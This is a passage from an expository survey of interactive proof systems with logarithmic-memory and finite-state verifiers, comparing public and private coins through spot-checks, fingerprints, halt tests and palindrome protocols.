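A large H also makes the prover's polynomials longer. In the example, one polynomial can have 2,047 coefficients, or about 82,000 bits. A verifier that reads the coefficients once can draw the random point first, calculate the polynomial's value there as they arrive, and announce the point afterwards. This fits Goldwasser and colleagues' description of public coins, which requires only that the verifier's messages consist of its coin tosses. Condon's definition is stricter because the prover sees each toss immediately, and the proof that the verifier can check no more than P relies on this.

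### Faster verifiers

Later work has mostly reduced the running time of the verifier or the prover. Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, considers algorithms that run in time T with memory S. A matrix records which configurations of the algorithm lead to which in one step. Squaring it gives the configurations two steps apart, and about log T repeated squarings reach T steps. The protocol works backwards through the squarings, with one sum-check for each.

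Cook's verifier uses public coins and memory close to S. Up to logarithmic factors, its running time is S · log T + n, compared with (S + n) · log T for Shamir's protocol and S² · log T + n for the layered protocol. For an input of a million symbols, S = 1,000 and T = 2^1000, these formulas give about 2 million for Cook's protocol and about a billion for each of the other two.

Cook's verifier needs an extra factor of log T for nondeterministic algorithms, which may guess. *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space* (Cook and Rothblum, 2023) removed this factor. Its protocol also covers algorithms that alternate between existential and universal choices, and the verifier's running time grows with the number of alternations.

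In Cook's protocol, the prover's time is exponential in S, which can be far more than the original computation's time T. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, keep the prover's time polynomial in T. Their verifier runs in time polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). If T is n^(log n), then log T is (log n)² and 2^√(log T) is n, so the verifier runs in polynomial time whenever S is polynomial. The previous best result, from 2025, allowed a polynomial-time verifier only for T up to about n^√(log n / log log n). Both results concern the verifier's time, so neither lowers the memory bound for P.

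### Only a few public coins

All these protocols use far more than O(log n) random bits. A verifier with logarithmic memory and only O(log n) public coins can check every language in NL, because the prover can present the usual certificate, which the verifier can check without coins. Condon and Ladner proved in 1988 that every language such a verifier can check is in LOGCFL, which is contained in NC.

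In their proof, the possible conversations form a tree that branches at each coin toss. With 10 coins, the tree has at most 1,024 leaves. A nondeterministic machine can explore the tree, guessing the prover's messages and counting the leaves at which the verifier accepts. At each toss, the machine puts the current configuration on a stack, follows the branch for heads and later returns for tails. Nondeterministic machines with such a stack, O(log n) bits of other memory and polynomial time can decide exactly the languages in LOGCFL.

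The machine guesses the prover's next message once for each sequence of tosses so far. This is correct only because the prover sees those tosses. If the coins are hidden, the prover must give the same answer on branches it cannot tell apart, and the same number of coins is then enough to check all of NP.

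## Logarithmic memory and coins the prover cannot see

Suppose a prover claims to know truth values that satisfy a formula with 1,000 variables, and repeats all of them before each bracketed clause. A verifier with logarithmic memory and no coins cannot reliably tell whether the prover has changed a value between repetitions. If the verifier can flip coins hidden from the prover, it can pick one variable at random, remember its value and check that the value stays the same. This test detects any change with probability at least 1/1,000, and the verifier can repeat it with a new variable.

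Condon gives the following classes for a verifier with logarithmic memory and private coins. With one-way messages, the prover sends symbols and receives nothing back.

| Further limit | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|
| O(log n) random bits | NP | NP |
| Polynomial time | NP | PSPACE |
| None | At least NP, at most nondeterministic double-exponential time | At least EXPTIME, at most alternating double-exponential time |

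Double-exponential time means 2^(2^p(n)) steps for some polynomial p. If the prover could see the coins, these verifiers could check only languages in P.

### Spot-checking a computation

For any language in NP, there is a nondeterministic machine that has an accepting computation of polynomial length on every yes-instance. The prover sends the configurations of this computation in order, along with the machine's choice at each step. The verifier can compare the first configuration with the input and check that the last one is accepting. It must also check that each configuration follows from the one before, although it cannot store a whole configuration.

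Suppose each configuration has 1,024 symbols. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Before the prover recites a configuration, the verifier tosses 10 hidden coins to pick a position j.
2. During the recital, it counts the symbols and stores the four around position j that determine the symbol at position j one step later.
3. It applies the machine's rule to these four symbols and remembers the result.
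4. When the prover reaches position j of the next configuration, the verifier compares the symbol with the result and rejects if they differ.

The verifier picks a position in the new configuration before it finishes checking the old one. It therefore needs two pointers and a counter, about 30 bits in total, plus room for a few symbols.

On a no-instance, the machine has no accepting computation, so the prover must at some point recite a configuration that does not follow from the previous one. At least one of its 1,024 symbols is wrong, and the verifier has picked that position with probability at least 1/1,024. Every recital must contain at least one such error, though the error can be different each time. After k recitals, the probability that the prover has escaped detection is at most (1,023/1,024)^k, which falls below 1% at about 4,700 recitals. If the computation takes 1,000 steps,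 the verifier reads about 4.8 billion symbols, a number that is polynomial in the length of the input. The verifier never rejects an honest prover.

All of this depends on hiding j from the prover. The verifier tests only one symbol of each new configuration. A prover who knew its position could get that symbol right, change any of the other 1,023, and jump from the true computation to one that ends in acceptance. The verifier would never detect the jump, no matter how many recitals it requested.

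The verifier sends no messages in this protocol, so the recitals amount to a certificate that it reads once. A verifier without coins needs to reread its certificate to check all of NP, and hidden coins remove that need.

### PSPACE in polynomial time

Shamir's theorem gives every language in PSPACE an interactive proof, but the verifier may need polynomial memory. Condon, and independently Rompel, showed that a verifier with logarithmic memory can rely on the prover to store the information instead.

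To simulate a public-coin proof in which an honest prover always succeeds, such as one based on sum-check, the small verifier has the prover recite the original verifier's configurations, including everything on its work tape. Whenever the original verifier would toss a coin, the small verifier tosses one and announces the result. It keeps only the positions of its spot-checks secret.

If the claim is false, the original verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3. So with probability at least 2/3, the prover must either let the original verifier reject or recite a false step. If configurations have 1,024 symbols, the small verifier catches a false step with probability at least 1/1,024, so it rejects in each run with probability at least 1/1,536. About 7,100 runs reduce the prover's chance of avoiding rejection to 1%.

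The small verifier never has to re-read its random bits, unlike the verifier in the conference version of Shamir's protocol. Each configuration in the recited computation includes those bits, and a spot-check may catch a prover who alters one.

The verifier cannot check more than PSPACE in polynomial time, because even a polynomial-time verifier with ample memory cannot.

### EXPTIME and a test that replaces a counter

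Without a time limit, the verifier can check every language in EXPTIME. Alternating machines with polynomial memory decide exactly these languages, for the same reason that alternating machines with logarithmic memory decide exactly P. The prover now recites one play of the alternating machine's game. The prover makes its own choices, while the verifier chooses the refuter's moves by tossing coins and announces them. The verifier spot-checks each step in secret and rejects if it finds an error or if the play ends in a rejecting configuration.

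Suppose the claim is false and each play has 1,000 configurations of 1,024 symbols. The coins make all the refuter's winning choices with probability at least 2^−1,000. The prover must then lose or recite a false step, which the verifier catches with probability at least 2^−10. The verifier may therefore need about 2^1,010 plays to detect that the claim is false. In the full construction, a play can be exponentially long, so the number of plays is double-exponential. The verifier cannot count that many plays, or even the configurations in one play.

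Condon's solution, essentially due to Dwork and Stockmeyer, is a halt test. For each configuration in a play, the verifier tosses a polynomial number of extra coins, say 20. At the end of the play, it accepts if all these coins came up heads. It needs only one bit to remember whether any of them has come up tails, and a 5-bit counter for the 20 coins.

If each play has 1,000 configurations, the probability that all the coins come up heads is 2^−20,000, so the verifier hears about 10^6,020 plays on average before it accepts a true claim. Counting that high would take 20,000 bits of memory.

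A dishonest prover might recite very short plays, which pass the halt test more easily. The machine's rules guard against this by making every genuine play the same length, so a short play must contain a false step. Even a play of two configurations passes the halt test with probability only 2^−40, while the spot-check catches a false step with probability at least 2^−10. In this example, the verifier is over a billion times more likely to reject a false claim than to accept it.

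The prover could also recite a single play forever. Since every genuine play ends, an endless recital must contain infinitely many false steps, and the verifier eventually catches one with probability 1.

### An exponential saving of memory

Hidden coins provably add power to a verifier with logarithmic memory, because EXPTIME is strictly larger than P. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem that hiding the coins adds no power therefore has no counterpart for such verifiers.

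Condon's general theorem treats the proof as a game in which the prover chooses some moves and coin flips decide the others. If a game with visible coins uses memory s(n), where s(n) is at least n, a game with hidden coins can simulate it with memory of order log s(n). The smaller verifier needs pointers into the larger verifier's memory, but not a copy of its contents. A pointer into a memory of a million cells takes 20 bits.

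The saving can greatly increase the running time. With Condon's method, a verifier with visible coins and logarithmic memory can check membership in any language in P in exponential expected time, while the protocol for EXPTIME takes double-exponential expected time.

### How long the verifier can keep running

An ordinary algorithm can find the prover's best chance from each configuration by solving equations when the coins are visible. If they are hidden, the prover does not know the verifier's configuration, and its best message may depend on the whole conversation. *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 1989) instead proves an upper bound by first showing a limit on how long the verifier can run on a no-instance before it rejects.

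Suppose the messages are one-way and the prover can send only the symbols a and b. Between symbols, the verifier moves at random from one configuration to another. A matrix A contains the probabilities of these moves after a, and B contains those after b. If the prover sends "abba", the verifier moves according to A, B, B and A in turn. This process is a time-varying Markov chain, because the matrix can change from one step to the next.

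The argument is simplest if the verifier eventually halts with probability 1 whatever the prover sends. Suppose there are m configurations, including the halting one:

1. After each symbol, consider the set of configurations that the verifier might be in. There are at most 2^m such sets, so one of them must recur within 2^m symbols.
2. If the verifier had no chance of halting in that time, the prover could send the symbols between the two occurrences over and over. The verifier would then never halt, contrary to the assumption.
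3. The verifier therefore has some chance of halting within 2^m symbols. Every possible move has probability at least 2^−m, so that chance is at least (2^−m)^(2^m).

For m = 3, the verifier halts within 8 symbols with probability at least 8^−8, or about 1 in 17 million. For m = 10, the lower bound on the probability of halting within 1,024 symbols is only about 1 in 10^3,082. The same bound applies to each successive block of symbols, so the verifier almost certainly halts if the prover sends enough of them. A verifier with logarithmic memory has polynomially many configurations, so the number of symbols needed is at most double-exponential in a polynomial.

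Condon and Lipton also cover verifiers that sometimes fail to halt. If the verifier halts with probability at least p for every prover, it halts within k · 2^m · 2^(m · 2^m) symbols with probability at least p − 2^−k. With two-way messages, the prover can choose each symbol in response to what the verifier has sent, so a tree of possible symbols replaces the single string. The same bound applies.

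To obtain the upper bound on languages, Condon and Lipton give the verifier a clock and make it accept if time runs out. This can only raise the chance of accepting a yes-instance, and the original verifier has probably rejected a no-instance by the time the clock runs out. An alternating machine can decide the outcome of the timed conversation in time polynomial in its length, so double-exponential time is enough for it to decide every language that the verifier can check. If the messages are one-way, a nondeterministic machine can guess the prover's string and multiply the matrices instead.

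The bound depends on strong error. Condon and Lipton show that, under weak error, even a verifier with constant memory can check languages that no algorithm can decide.

The time bound is close to the best possible. Condon and Lipton describe a verifier that makes the prover count through all n-bit numbers in binary. The verifier spot-checks that a bit changes only when all the lower bits are 1, as in the step from 0111 to 1000. It also tosses a coin for each number and halts if every toss in a full count comes up heads. For n = 10, it needs 2^1,024 counts on average to halt, or about 10^308.

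This example shows that the verifier can run for double-exponential time, but not that it can use the time to check harder languages. Condon notes that all known protocols with logarithmic memory repeat an exponentially long procedure a double-exponential number of times. A proof that every protocol can take this form would lower the upper bound, while a protocol with a different structure might raise the lower bound above EXPTIME. Condon and Lipton left a similar gap open for finite-state verifiers, and *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2012) still cited their upper bound 23 years later.

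### The max word problem

If the messages are one-way and the verifier must finish in polynomial time, it can check exactly the languages in NP. Spot-checks cover all of these languages, and the same matrices show that the verifier can check no others. If the prover sends k symbols, the verifier's chance of acceptance is one entry of the product of the k matrices that the symbols select. A nondeterministic machine can guess the symbols, multiply the matrices and check whether that entry exceeds ½, so the language is in NP.

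The underlying problem is the max word problem for matrices. Given a set of matrices, two vectors v and w, a length k and a threshold c, the task is to decide whether some sequence of k matrices from the set, with repeats allowed, satisfies v · M1 · … · Mk · w^T > c.

Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Take v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the result is the second entry of the final vector. With k = 4, the sequence AAAA turns v into (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and then (1, 4), which gives 4. The sequence ABAA turns it into (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3) and then (2, 5), which gives 5, so the answer is yes for c = 4. The maximum over all 16 sequences is 5, but for k = 100 there are 2^100 sequences, too many to try.

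Condon's *The complexity of the max word problem* (1991) proves that the problem is NP-complete and that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum within any constant factor unless P = NP.

Spot-checks explain why even approximating the maximum is hard. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could find a value within a factor of 50 of the maximum. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, we would write down the matrices of a verifier that receives 4,700 recitals. If the formula is satisfiable, some sequence of symbols makes the verifier accept with probability 1. Otherwise, every sequence makes it accept with probability at most about 0.01. The algorithm's answer would distinguish these cases and so decide an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. With more recitals, the same argument works for any larger constant factor.

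To Condon's knowledge, this was the first use of interactive proofs to show that an NP-complete problem is hard to approximate. The result also applies to probabilistic finite automata, which read a word one symbol at a time and change state at random. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability with which such an automaton accepts a word of length n.

### Only a few hidden coins

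With O(log n) private random bits, the verifier can check exactly the languages in NP, whether the messages are one-way or two-way.

To see why it can check no more, suppose the verifier tosses 10 coins, all at the start. Each of the 1,024 possible toss sequences leads to a deterministic run of polynomial length. Condon and Ladner (1992), in *Interactive proof systems with polynomially bounded strategies*, note that with so few tosses the prover always has a strategy of polynomial size. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess the prover's replies in all 1,024 runs, check that the prover gives the same reply whenever it has received the same messages, and count the runs that end in acceptance.

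Spot-checking uses too many random bits to show that O(log n) private bits are enough for all of NP. In the example with 1,000 steps, the 4,700 recitals use about 47 million random bits. Condon and Ladner's 1988 proof instead uses Lipton's test for comparing two multisets, which are collections where elements can repeat and order doesn't matter.

One way to turn satisfiability into such a comparison is to have the prover list the truth value of every occurrence of a variable twice:

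- The first list goes through the formula bracket by bracket, and the verifier checks that each bracket is true.
- The second list goes through the occurrences variable by variable, and the verifier checks that each variable always has the same value.

The verifier needs only a few bits for each check. If both lists give the same value to every occurrence, the formula is satisfiable. The verifier cannot compare the lists entry by entry, because they are in different orders and it cannot store either one.

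It can compare short fingerprints instead. It secretly picks a random number r modulo a prime p. If the entries of a list are a1, a2, …, ak, a suitable fingerprint is

(r − a1) · (r − a2) · … · (r − ak) modulo p.

The order of the factors makes no difference, and the verifier can update the product as each entry arrives.

For example, the unsatisfiable formula "x and not x" has two occurrences of x. The number 2i + 1 means that x is true at occurrence i, and 2i means that it is false. To make both brackets true, the prover must call x true in the first and false in the second, so the first list is 3, 4. In the second list, x must have the same value both times. If the prover calls it true, the list is 3, 5. With p = 101 and r = 10, the fingerprints are 7 · 6 = 42 and 7 · 5 = 35, so the verifier rejects. The fingerprints agree only if r = 3, which happens with probability 1/101.

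In general, each fingerprint is the value at r of a polynomial of degree k. If p is larger than every entry, different multisets give different polynomials. Two such polynomials agree at no more than k points, so the verifier misses a difference with probability at most k/p. A formula with 5,000 brackets of three variables has 15,000 occurrences, so a prime just above 1.5 million keeps the error below 1%, and the verifier needs about 21 random bits. *INF561 Lecture 2* (2012) uses a similar polynomial to compare strings, where order matters. For strings of length n and a prime of about n², the error is at most 1/n.

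A prover who knew r could choose false values that give matching fingerprints. A verifier with enough memory could prevent this by storing both lists and then drawing r openly. A verifier with little memory has to update the fingerprints while it listens, so it needs r from the start and has to keep it hidden.

A constant number of hidden coins does not help a verifier with logarithmic memory. Say and Yakaryılmaz prove that such a verifier can still check only languages in NL, even with two-way messages and weak error. Three coins, for example, allow only eight possible runs, so a nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory can follow all eight at once while it guesses the prover's replies.

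## Verifiers with a fixed amount of memory

A finite-state verifier cannot directly use the spot-checks from the previous section, because they require storing a position in a configuration, and on a long input that position doesn't fit in a fixed memory. The verifier can still move its head back and forth over the input, and the head's position can partly replace a stored number. In *Finite state verifiers I*, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1992) studied what such a verifier can check with a prover's help. If a verifier has logarithmic memory and must finish in polynomial time, hiding its coins adds power only if P and PSPACE differ, but with constant memory it adds power whether or not they differ.

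### Checking palindromes with a hidden coin

A finite-state verifier without coins cannot recognise palindromes, even if it hears a refuter as well as a prover. With hidden coins, it needs only the prover. In the protocol by Dwork and Stockmeyer, which Condon uses as an introductory example, the prover sends the whole input again and again:

1. Before each recital, the verifier tosses a hidden coin.
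2. If the coin shows heads, the verifier compares the prover's symbols with the input from left to right.
3. If it shows tails, the verifier compares them with the input from right to left.
4. The verifier rejects at the first mismatch and accepts after k recitals without one.

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so an honest prover always passes. If the input is not a palindrome, no string matches it in both directions, so whatever the prover sends fails at least one of the two comparisons. The verifier makes that comparison with probability ½.

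Take the input aabba, which reads abbaa backwards. A dishonest prover has to guess the coin each time:

| Recital | Prover sends | Hidden coin | Verifier expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aabba | Heads | aabba | Match |
| 2 | abbaa | Tails | abbaa | Match |
| 3 | aabba | Tails | abbaa | Mismatch at the second symbol |

The prover guesses three coin flips correctly with probability 1/8 and ten with probability 1/1,024. A compromise such as aabaa is worse for the prover, because it fails both comparisons. Ten flips are enough for an input of any length, and the verifier has to remember only the direction and the number of recitals so far.

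A prover that saw the coins would send aabba after heads and abbaa after tails, and would never fail. The verifier cannot prevent this by tossing the coin after the prover finishes sending the string, because by then the string is no longer in its memory.

The honest prover only repeats a string that the verifier can already read, but this gives the verifier the equivalent of a second reading head. Suppose the input is a palindrome and the verifier has to check whether its first half is one too. The verifier moves its head two cells to the right for every symbol it receives, so it reaches the right end when the prover is halfway through. Then it moves left one cell at a time, comparing the input with the remaining symbols from the prover. According to Condon, no finite-state machine can check this alone, so Dwork and Stockmeyer do not count the protocol as zero-knowledge, which would require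 it to reveal nothing except that the answer is yes.

### Why public coins are not enough

This protocol fails if the prover can see the verifier's coins, and Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that every other protocol for the same problem does too. The proof below is Condon's version, which is simpler because it assumes that the verifier always halts, with its head at the right end of the input.

Suppose a finite-state verifier with public coins accepts every palindrome with probability at least ¾ when the prover is honest, and every other string with probability at most ¼. Consider palindromes of the form ww^R, where w has length m and w^R is w written backwards. The prover always knows the verifier's configuration, so its replies need not depend on anything else.

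The head can enter w from the left or the right, in any of the verifier's |Q| states, and leave on either side, in any state. For each way of entering, each way of leaving has some probability. These d = 4|Q|² probabilities describe everything about w that can affect the rest of the run. Two strings are β-close if each of these probabilities is either zero for both strings or differs between them by a factor of at most β.

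The next step is to show that two different strings of the same length must be β-close if they are long enough:

1. Group the 2^m strings of length m according to which of the d probabilities are zero. There are at most 2^d groups, so one of them contains at least 2^(m−d) strings.
2. In that group, every nonzero probability is at least c^−m for some constant c. The reason is that if the head can leave w in a certain way, it can do so without repeating a configuration, and the number of configurations inside w is proportional to m.
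3. Divide the range from c^−m to 1 into intervals whose endpoints differ by a factor of β. The number of intervals is proportional to m, so d probabilities can fall into only about m^d combinations of intervals, up to a constant factor.
4. Since 2^(m−d) eventually exceeds any polynomial in m, two strings must share a combination.

A verifier with two states has d = 16. If the range of each probability is divided into 50m intervals, then strings of length m = 240 can fall into about 2^217 combinations of intervals. The group contains at least 2^224 strings, so at least two of them share a combination and are β-close.

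Let u and v be these two strings. The input vu^R is not a palindrome, but the prover can reply as it would on the palindrome vv^R while the head is in v, and as it would on the palindrome uu^R while the head is in u^R.

An honest run on uu^R has the same right half as this run, and the prover gives the same replies there. In the left halves, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most β. A Markov chain with s = 2|Q| + 3 states can represent either run, with one state for each verifier state on each side of the middle and three for starting, accepting and rejecting. A theorem by Leighton and Rivest implies that the two acceptance probabilities differ by a factor of at most β^(2s), however often the head crosses the middle.

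The number s does not depend on the length of the input, so we can choose β close enough to 1 before choosing m. For two states, s is 7, and β = 1.029 is small enough because ¾ divided by 1.029^14 is just over ½. The verifier then accepts vu^R with probability above ½. It should accept with probability at most ¼, so no such verifier exists.

The prover's trick depends on knowing which half the head is in. In the palindrome protocol, the hidden coin conceals exactly that.

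### What a verifier can do with public coins

Public coins are still useful. Freivalds showed in 1981 that a finite-state machine with coins and no prover can recognise the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This language is not regular, because a machine without coins would have to count the a's.

Condon and Lipton describe a variant of Freivalds's method that compares the two numbers without counting either. On each pass over the input, the machine runs two tests:

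- In the double test, it tosses two coins for each a and, separately, two coins for each b. The test succeeds if either series comes up all heads.
- In the sum test, it tosses one coin for every letter and then has a second, separate series of the same kind. The test again succeeds if either series comes up all heads.

With 10 a's and 10 b's, all four series have 20 tosses, so both tests are equally likely to succeed. With 10 a's and 20 b's, the double test succeeds with probability at least 2^−20, because one of its series has only 20 tosses. Both series in the sum test have 30 tosses, so that test succeeds with probability at most 2^−29. The double test is therefore at least 512 times as likely to succeed.

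The machine also rejects at once if the two numbers leave different remainders when divided by 10. Unequal numbers that pass this check differ by at least 10, which guarantees the factor of 512. The machine ignores passes on which both tests succeed or both fail. It accepts the first time only the sum test succeeds, and rejects if only the double test has succeeded five times before that happens. It therefore rejects equal numbers with probability 1/32 and accepts unequal numbers with probability at most about 1%.

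The method is slow. With 10 of each letter, exactly one of the tests succeeds about once in 262,000 passes, and with 20 of each, about once in 275 billion. Greenberg and Weiss proved that any machine without a prover needs exponential expected time for this language. Adding a prover does not reduce the expected time to polynomial if the coins are public.

A prover does help with the language of odd-length strings whose middle symbol is b. The prover points to the middle b, and the verifier compares the lengths of the two sides using Freivalds's method. Condon reports that no finite-state machine can recognise this language without a prover, and that a public-coin verifier cannot check it in polynomial time.

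### Public coins in polynomial time

Both examples take exponential time, and nobody has found a nonregular language that a public-coin finite-state verifier can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time finite-state machine with only coins or only a prover recognizes just the regular languages. Dwork and Stockmeyer asked whether this is still true when the machine has both.

They found one sign that the combination may be stronger. If a string x is padded with 2^|x| extra symbols, where |x| is the length of x, a test that takes exponential time on x takes only polynomial time in the length of the padded string. A public-coin verifier can therefore tell in polynomial time whether x has a b in the middle, which a finite-state machine without a prover cannot do even on padded strings. But this works only if someone guarantees that the padding has the right length. A public-coin verifier cannot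 check that in polynomial time, so the example does not show that it can recognize a nonregular language in polynomial time.

Condon, Hellerstein and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Power of Finite Automata with Both Nondeterministic and Probabilistic States* that the verifier can check only regular languages if it reads its input in one direction. They also proved that a polynomial-time verifier whose head moves both ways cannot check both a nonregular language and its complement.

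The proof represents a language as a table with a row and a column for each string of length up to n. The entry in row x and column y is 1 if the string xy belongs to the language and 0 otherwise. A tile is a set of rows and a set of columns that have a 1 wherever they cross. The question is how many tiles it takes to cover all the 1s.

For strings with an even number of a's, two tiles are enough. One combines the rows and columns whose strings have an even number of a's, and the other combines those with an odd number. Condon and colleagues show that a language is regular if and only if some fixed number of tiles is enough for every n.

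For the language of strings of a's followed by equally many b's, the table has a row for each number of a's from 0 to n and a column for each number of b's from 0 to n. An entry is 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Any tile containing two of these 1s would also contain a 0, which isn't allowed, so the table needs at least n + 1 tiles. If a public-coin verifier with fixed memory could check this language in polynomial time, the number of tiles needed would be at most polynomial in log n. No such verifier exists, because n + 1 grows faster than any polynomial in log n. For n = 1,000,000, for example, the table needs at least 1,000,001 tiles, while a bound of (log n)³ would allow only about 8,000.

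For any nonregular language, either the language or its complement needs at least 2^(c·√log n) tiles for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n. This exceeds every polynomial in log n for large n, so such verifiers cannot check both. The argument cannot rule out each nonregular language on its own, because some need only about log n tiles. To settle the question, it would be enough to show that whenever such a verifier can check a language, another can check its complement. *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers* (Gezer and Say, 2025) still lists the question as open.

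### The input as a ruler

A finite-state verifier with private coins and no time limit can check every language that an ordinary machine can decide in time 2^O(n), meaning at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c. This class strictly contains P. With public coins, the verifier can check only some of the languages in P.

The protocol works like the one for EXPTIME in the previous section, but the alternating machine uses only linear memory, so the configurations the prover sends can be as long as the input.

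Suppose the input and each configuration have eight symbols, and the verifier checks the third symbol of a configuration. It stores that symbol and its neighbours, then moves its head from the left end of the input to the right, one cell for each symbol it receives. After eight cells, the prover has reached the third symbol of the next configuration, so the verifier doesn't need to store the symbol's position.

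The verifier also cannot choose a position uniformly at random, because it does not know how many positions there are. Condon notes that a simple method that favours early symbols is enough. For example, the verifier could toss a hidden coin at each symbol and start measuring at the first heads. It would then choose the first symbol with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, and so on. This method very rarely catches late errors, so the halt test has to succeed even more rarely, and the protocol may take double-exponential time.

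The class is smaller than the one for logarithmic memory because the verifier can measure only configurations of length proportional to n, using the position of its head on the input. With logarithmic memory, it can use a pointer of O(log n) bits to measure configurations of any polynomial length. Condon and Lipton prove an upper bound of alternating time 2^(2^O(n)), which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds as wide as the one for logarithmic memory.

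The same method works in polynomial time. A finite-state verifier with private coins can simulate any polynomial-time public-coin verifier that uses linear memory, because the prover can list that verifier's configurations. The resulting class contains an NP-complete language and every language that a public-coin finite-state verifier can check, however long that verifier takes. To check a language of the second kind, the linear-memory verifier gets from the prover the chance that the slow protocol accepts from each configuration, so it does not have to run that protocol. An algorithm without a prover would compute these chances by linear programming.

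### When the prover can talk forever

All these private-coin results use strong error. Under weak error, the verifier may run forever on no-instances. *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* (Lipton, 1989) showed that a finite-state verifier can then check every recursively enumerable language. A language is recursively enumerable if some program eventually confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on the others. One example is the set of programs that eventually halt, which no algorithm can decide.

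Condon and Lipton prove the theorem with a counter machine, which has a finite number of states and two counters that it can raise or lower by 1 and test for zero. Such machines can accept every recursively enumerable language. The prover repeatedly recites an accepting computation. At each step, it gives the machine's state and writes each counter's value as a row of marks, such as seven marks for 7.

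The verifier can check the states and moves directly. To check the counters, it has to compare rows of marks that may be too long to count, so it uses the double and sum tests. For example, if the machine raised a counter by 1, the verifier adds a mark to the old row and tests whether it is as long as the new one. The prover sends each row only once, but every row must agree with both the one before it and the one after it. The verifier therefore runs separate comparisons for the even and odd steps of each counter.

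It records a success for the double test only if that test wins every comparison in a recital, and likewise for the sum test. In slightly simplified form, the verifier rejects if the double test succeeds five times before the sum test succeeds once, and accepts otherwise:

- If the input is a yes-instance, an honest prover recites a correct computation. The tests are equally likely to succeed, so the verifier wrongly rejects with probability 1/32.
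- If it is a no-instance, there is no accepting computation, so every complete recital contains an error. The verifier notices a wrong state or move at once. A wrong counter makes the double test at least 512 times as likely to succeed, so the verifier wrongly accepts with probability of about 1% at most.

But if the counter machine runs forever on the input, the prover can truthfully recite its computation step by step without ever finishing. Every check succeeds, and the verifier never gives a verdict. Under weak error, this counts as a success because the verifier has not accepted.

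Someone who has waited a billion steps for a verdict cannot tell whether the verifier is about to accept or will never stop. A time limit would not help, because no computable limit is long enough for every yes-instance. Under strong error, the verifier can check only decidable languages, so the additional power under weak error comes entirely from allowing the verifier to never reach a verdict on some false claims.

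The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a one-way probabilistic automaton accepts any input with high probability, a question that had been open since the late 1960s. If the recitals are written on the automaton's input tape, the automaton can do the verifier's checks without a prover. It accepts some input with high probability exactly if the counter machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

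### A small number of hidden coins

The palindrome protocol needs only a constant number of hidden coins. The following table shows what a finite-state verifier can check with different numbers of coins:

| Coins | Languages |
|---|---|
| Constant number, public | Regular languages |
| Constant number, private | NL |
| Constant number private, polynomially many public | P, in polynomial time with a small chance of looping |
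| Unlimited, private | At least all languages decidable in time 2^O(n) |

A constant number of public coins does not let a finite-state verifier decide any more languages. Gezer and Say show this by replacing the coin tosses with a game between a prover and a refuter. If the verifier tosses three coins, for example, the prover names more than half of the eight possible toss sequences and claims that the verifier accepts on all of them. The refuter then chooses one of these sequences toss by toss, while the prover sends its messages. This game is a complete-information debate judged by a finite-state verifier without coins, so it can decide only regular languages.

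Say and Yakaryılmaz extend the palindrome protocol from two reading directions to any fixed number of heads, with a verifier that uses a constant number of private coins. Every language in NL has a multihead nondeterministic finite automaton that recognises it. At each step, the prover states what every head is reading and which move the automaton should make. The verifier secretly chooses one head, moves its own head in the same way, and rejects if the prover misreports what the chosen head reads.

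With four heads, the verifier needs two coins to choose a head, and it catches a lie with probability at least ¼. After 17 rounds and 34 coins, a prover who lies in every round avoids detection with probability below 1%. A verifier needs at least two coins to check any nonregular language. If it tosses only one coin and can err at all, it errs with probability at least ½, which the definition does not allow.

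This protocol works only under weak error, because a dishonest prover can claim forever that some head is still moving towards the end of the input. If the verifier is following a different head that is supposed to wait, the verifier will wait forever. With four heads, this can happen with probability ¾ in the first round.

Say and Yakaryılmaz satisfy strong error by using a single round and having the verifier reject at random before it begins. With four heads, the verifier does this with probability 3/8, so it accepts a true claim with probability 5/8 and rejects a false one with probability at least 3/8 + 5/8 · ¼ = 17/32. The error is at most 15/32, just under ½, and gets closer to ½ as the number of heads grows. Repeating the round would not reduce the error, because the prover could make the first one last forever. Gezer and Say cite their later result that the error can be arbitrarily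 small if the automaton with several heads runs in linear time.

### Adding public coins and a clock

Gezer and Say combine a constant number of private coins with polynomially many public ones. They start with the public-coin protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, which checks any language in P in polynomial time with logarithmic memory. They replace that memory with several input heads, then simulate those heads with a single head, as in the protocol for NL. Public coins supply the original protocol's randomness, so only the choice of head must stay secret.

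In most rounds, the verifier now times the simulation instead of checking a head, and it trusts all the prover's claims about the heads. It cannot count the steps, so it moves its own head randomly along the input and uses the time these random walks take as a clock. If the clock runs out before the simulation ends, the verifier rejects.

Suppose there are 10 heads and the verifier uses 10 private coins to choose what to do in each round. It follows each head with probability 1/1,024 and watches the clock the other 99% of the time. A prover who tries to make the verifier loop must lie about at least one head. This works only if the verifier is following one of the other nine, which has probability at most 9/1,024, or about 0.9%. Otherwise, the verifier catches the lie or the clock runs out, so the prover cannot try again.

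The prover could instead lie in a way that lets each round end normally. A false claim survives the original public-coin protocol with probability at most ½. When the claim would fail, the prover has to lie about a head, and the verifier catches that lie with probability at least 1/1,024. The prover therefore passes each round with probability at most 1 − 1/2,048, and its chance of passing about 9,430 rounds is at most 1%. These rounds use about 94,300 private coins, however long the input is. The clock may also run out too early and make the verifier reject a true claim, but a slower clock can make this as unlikely as desired.

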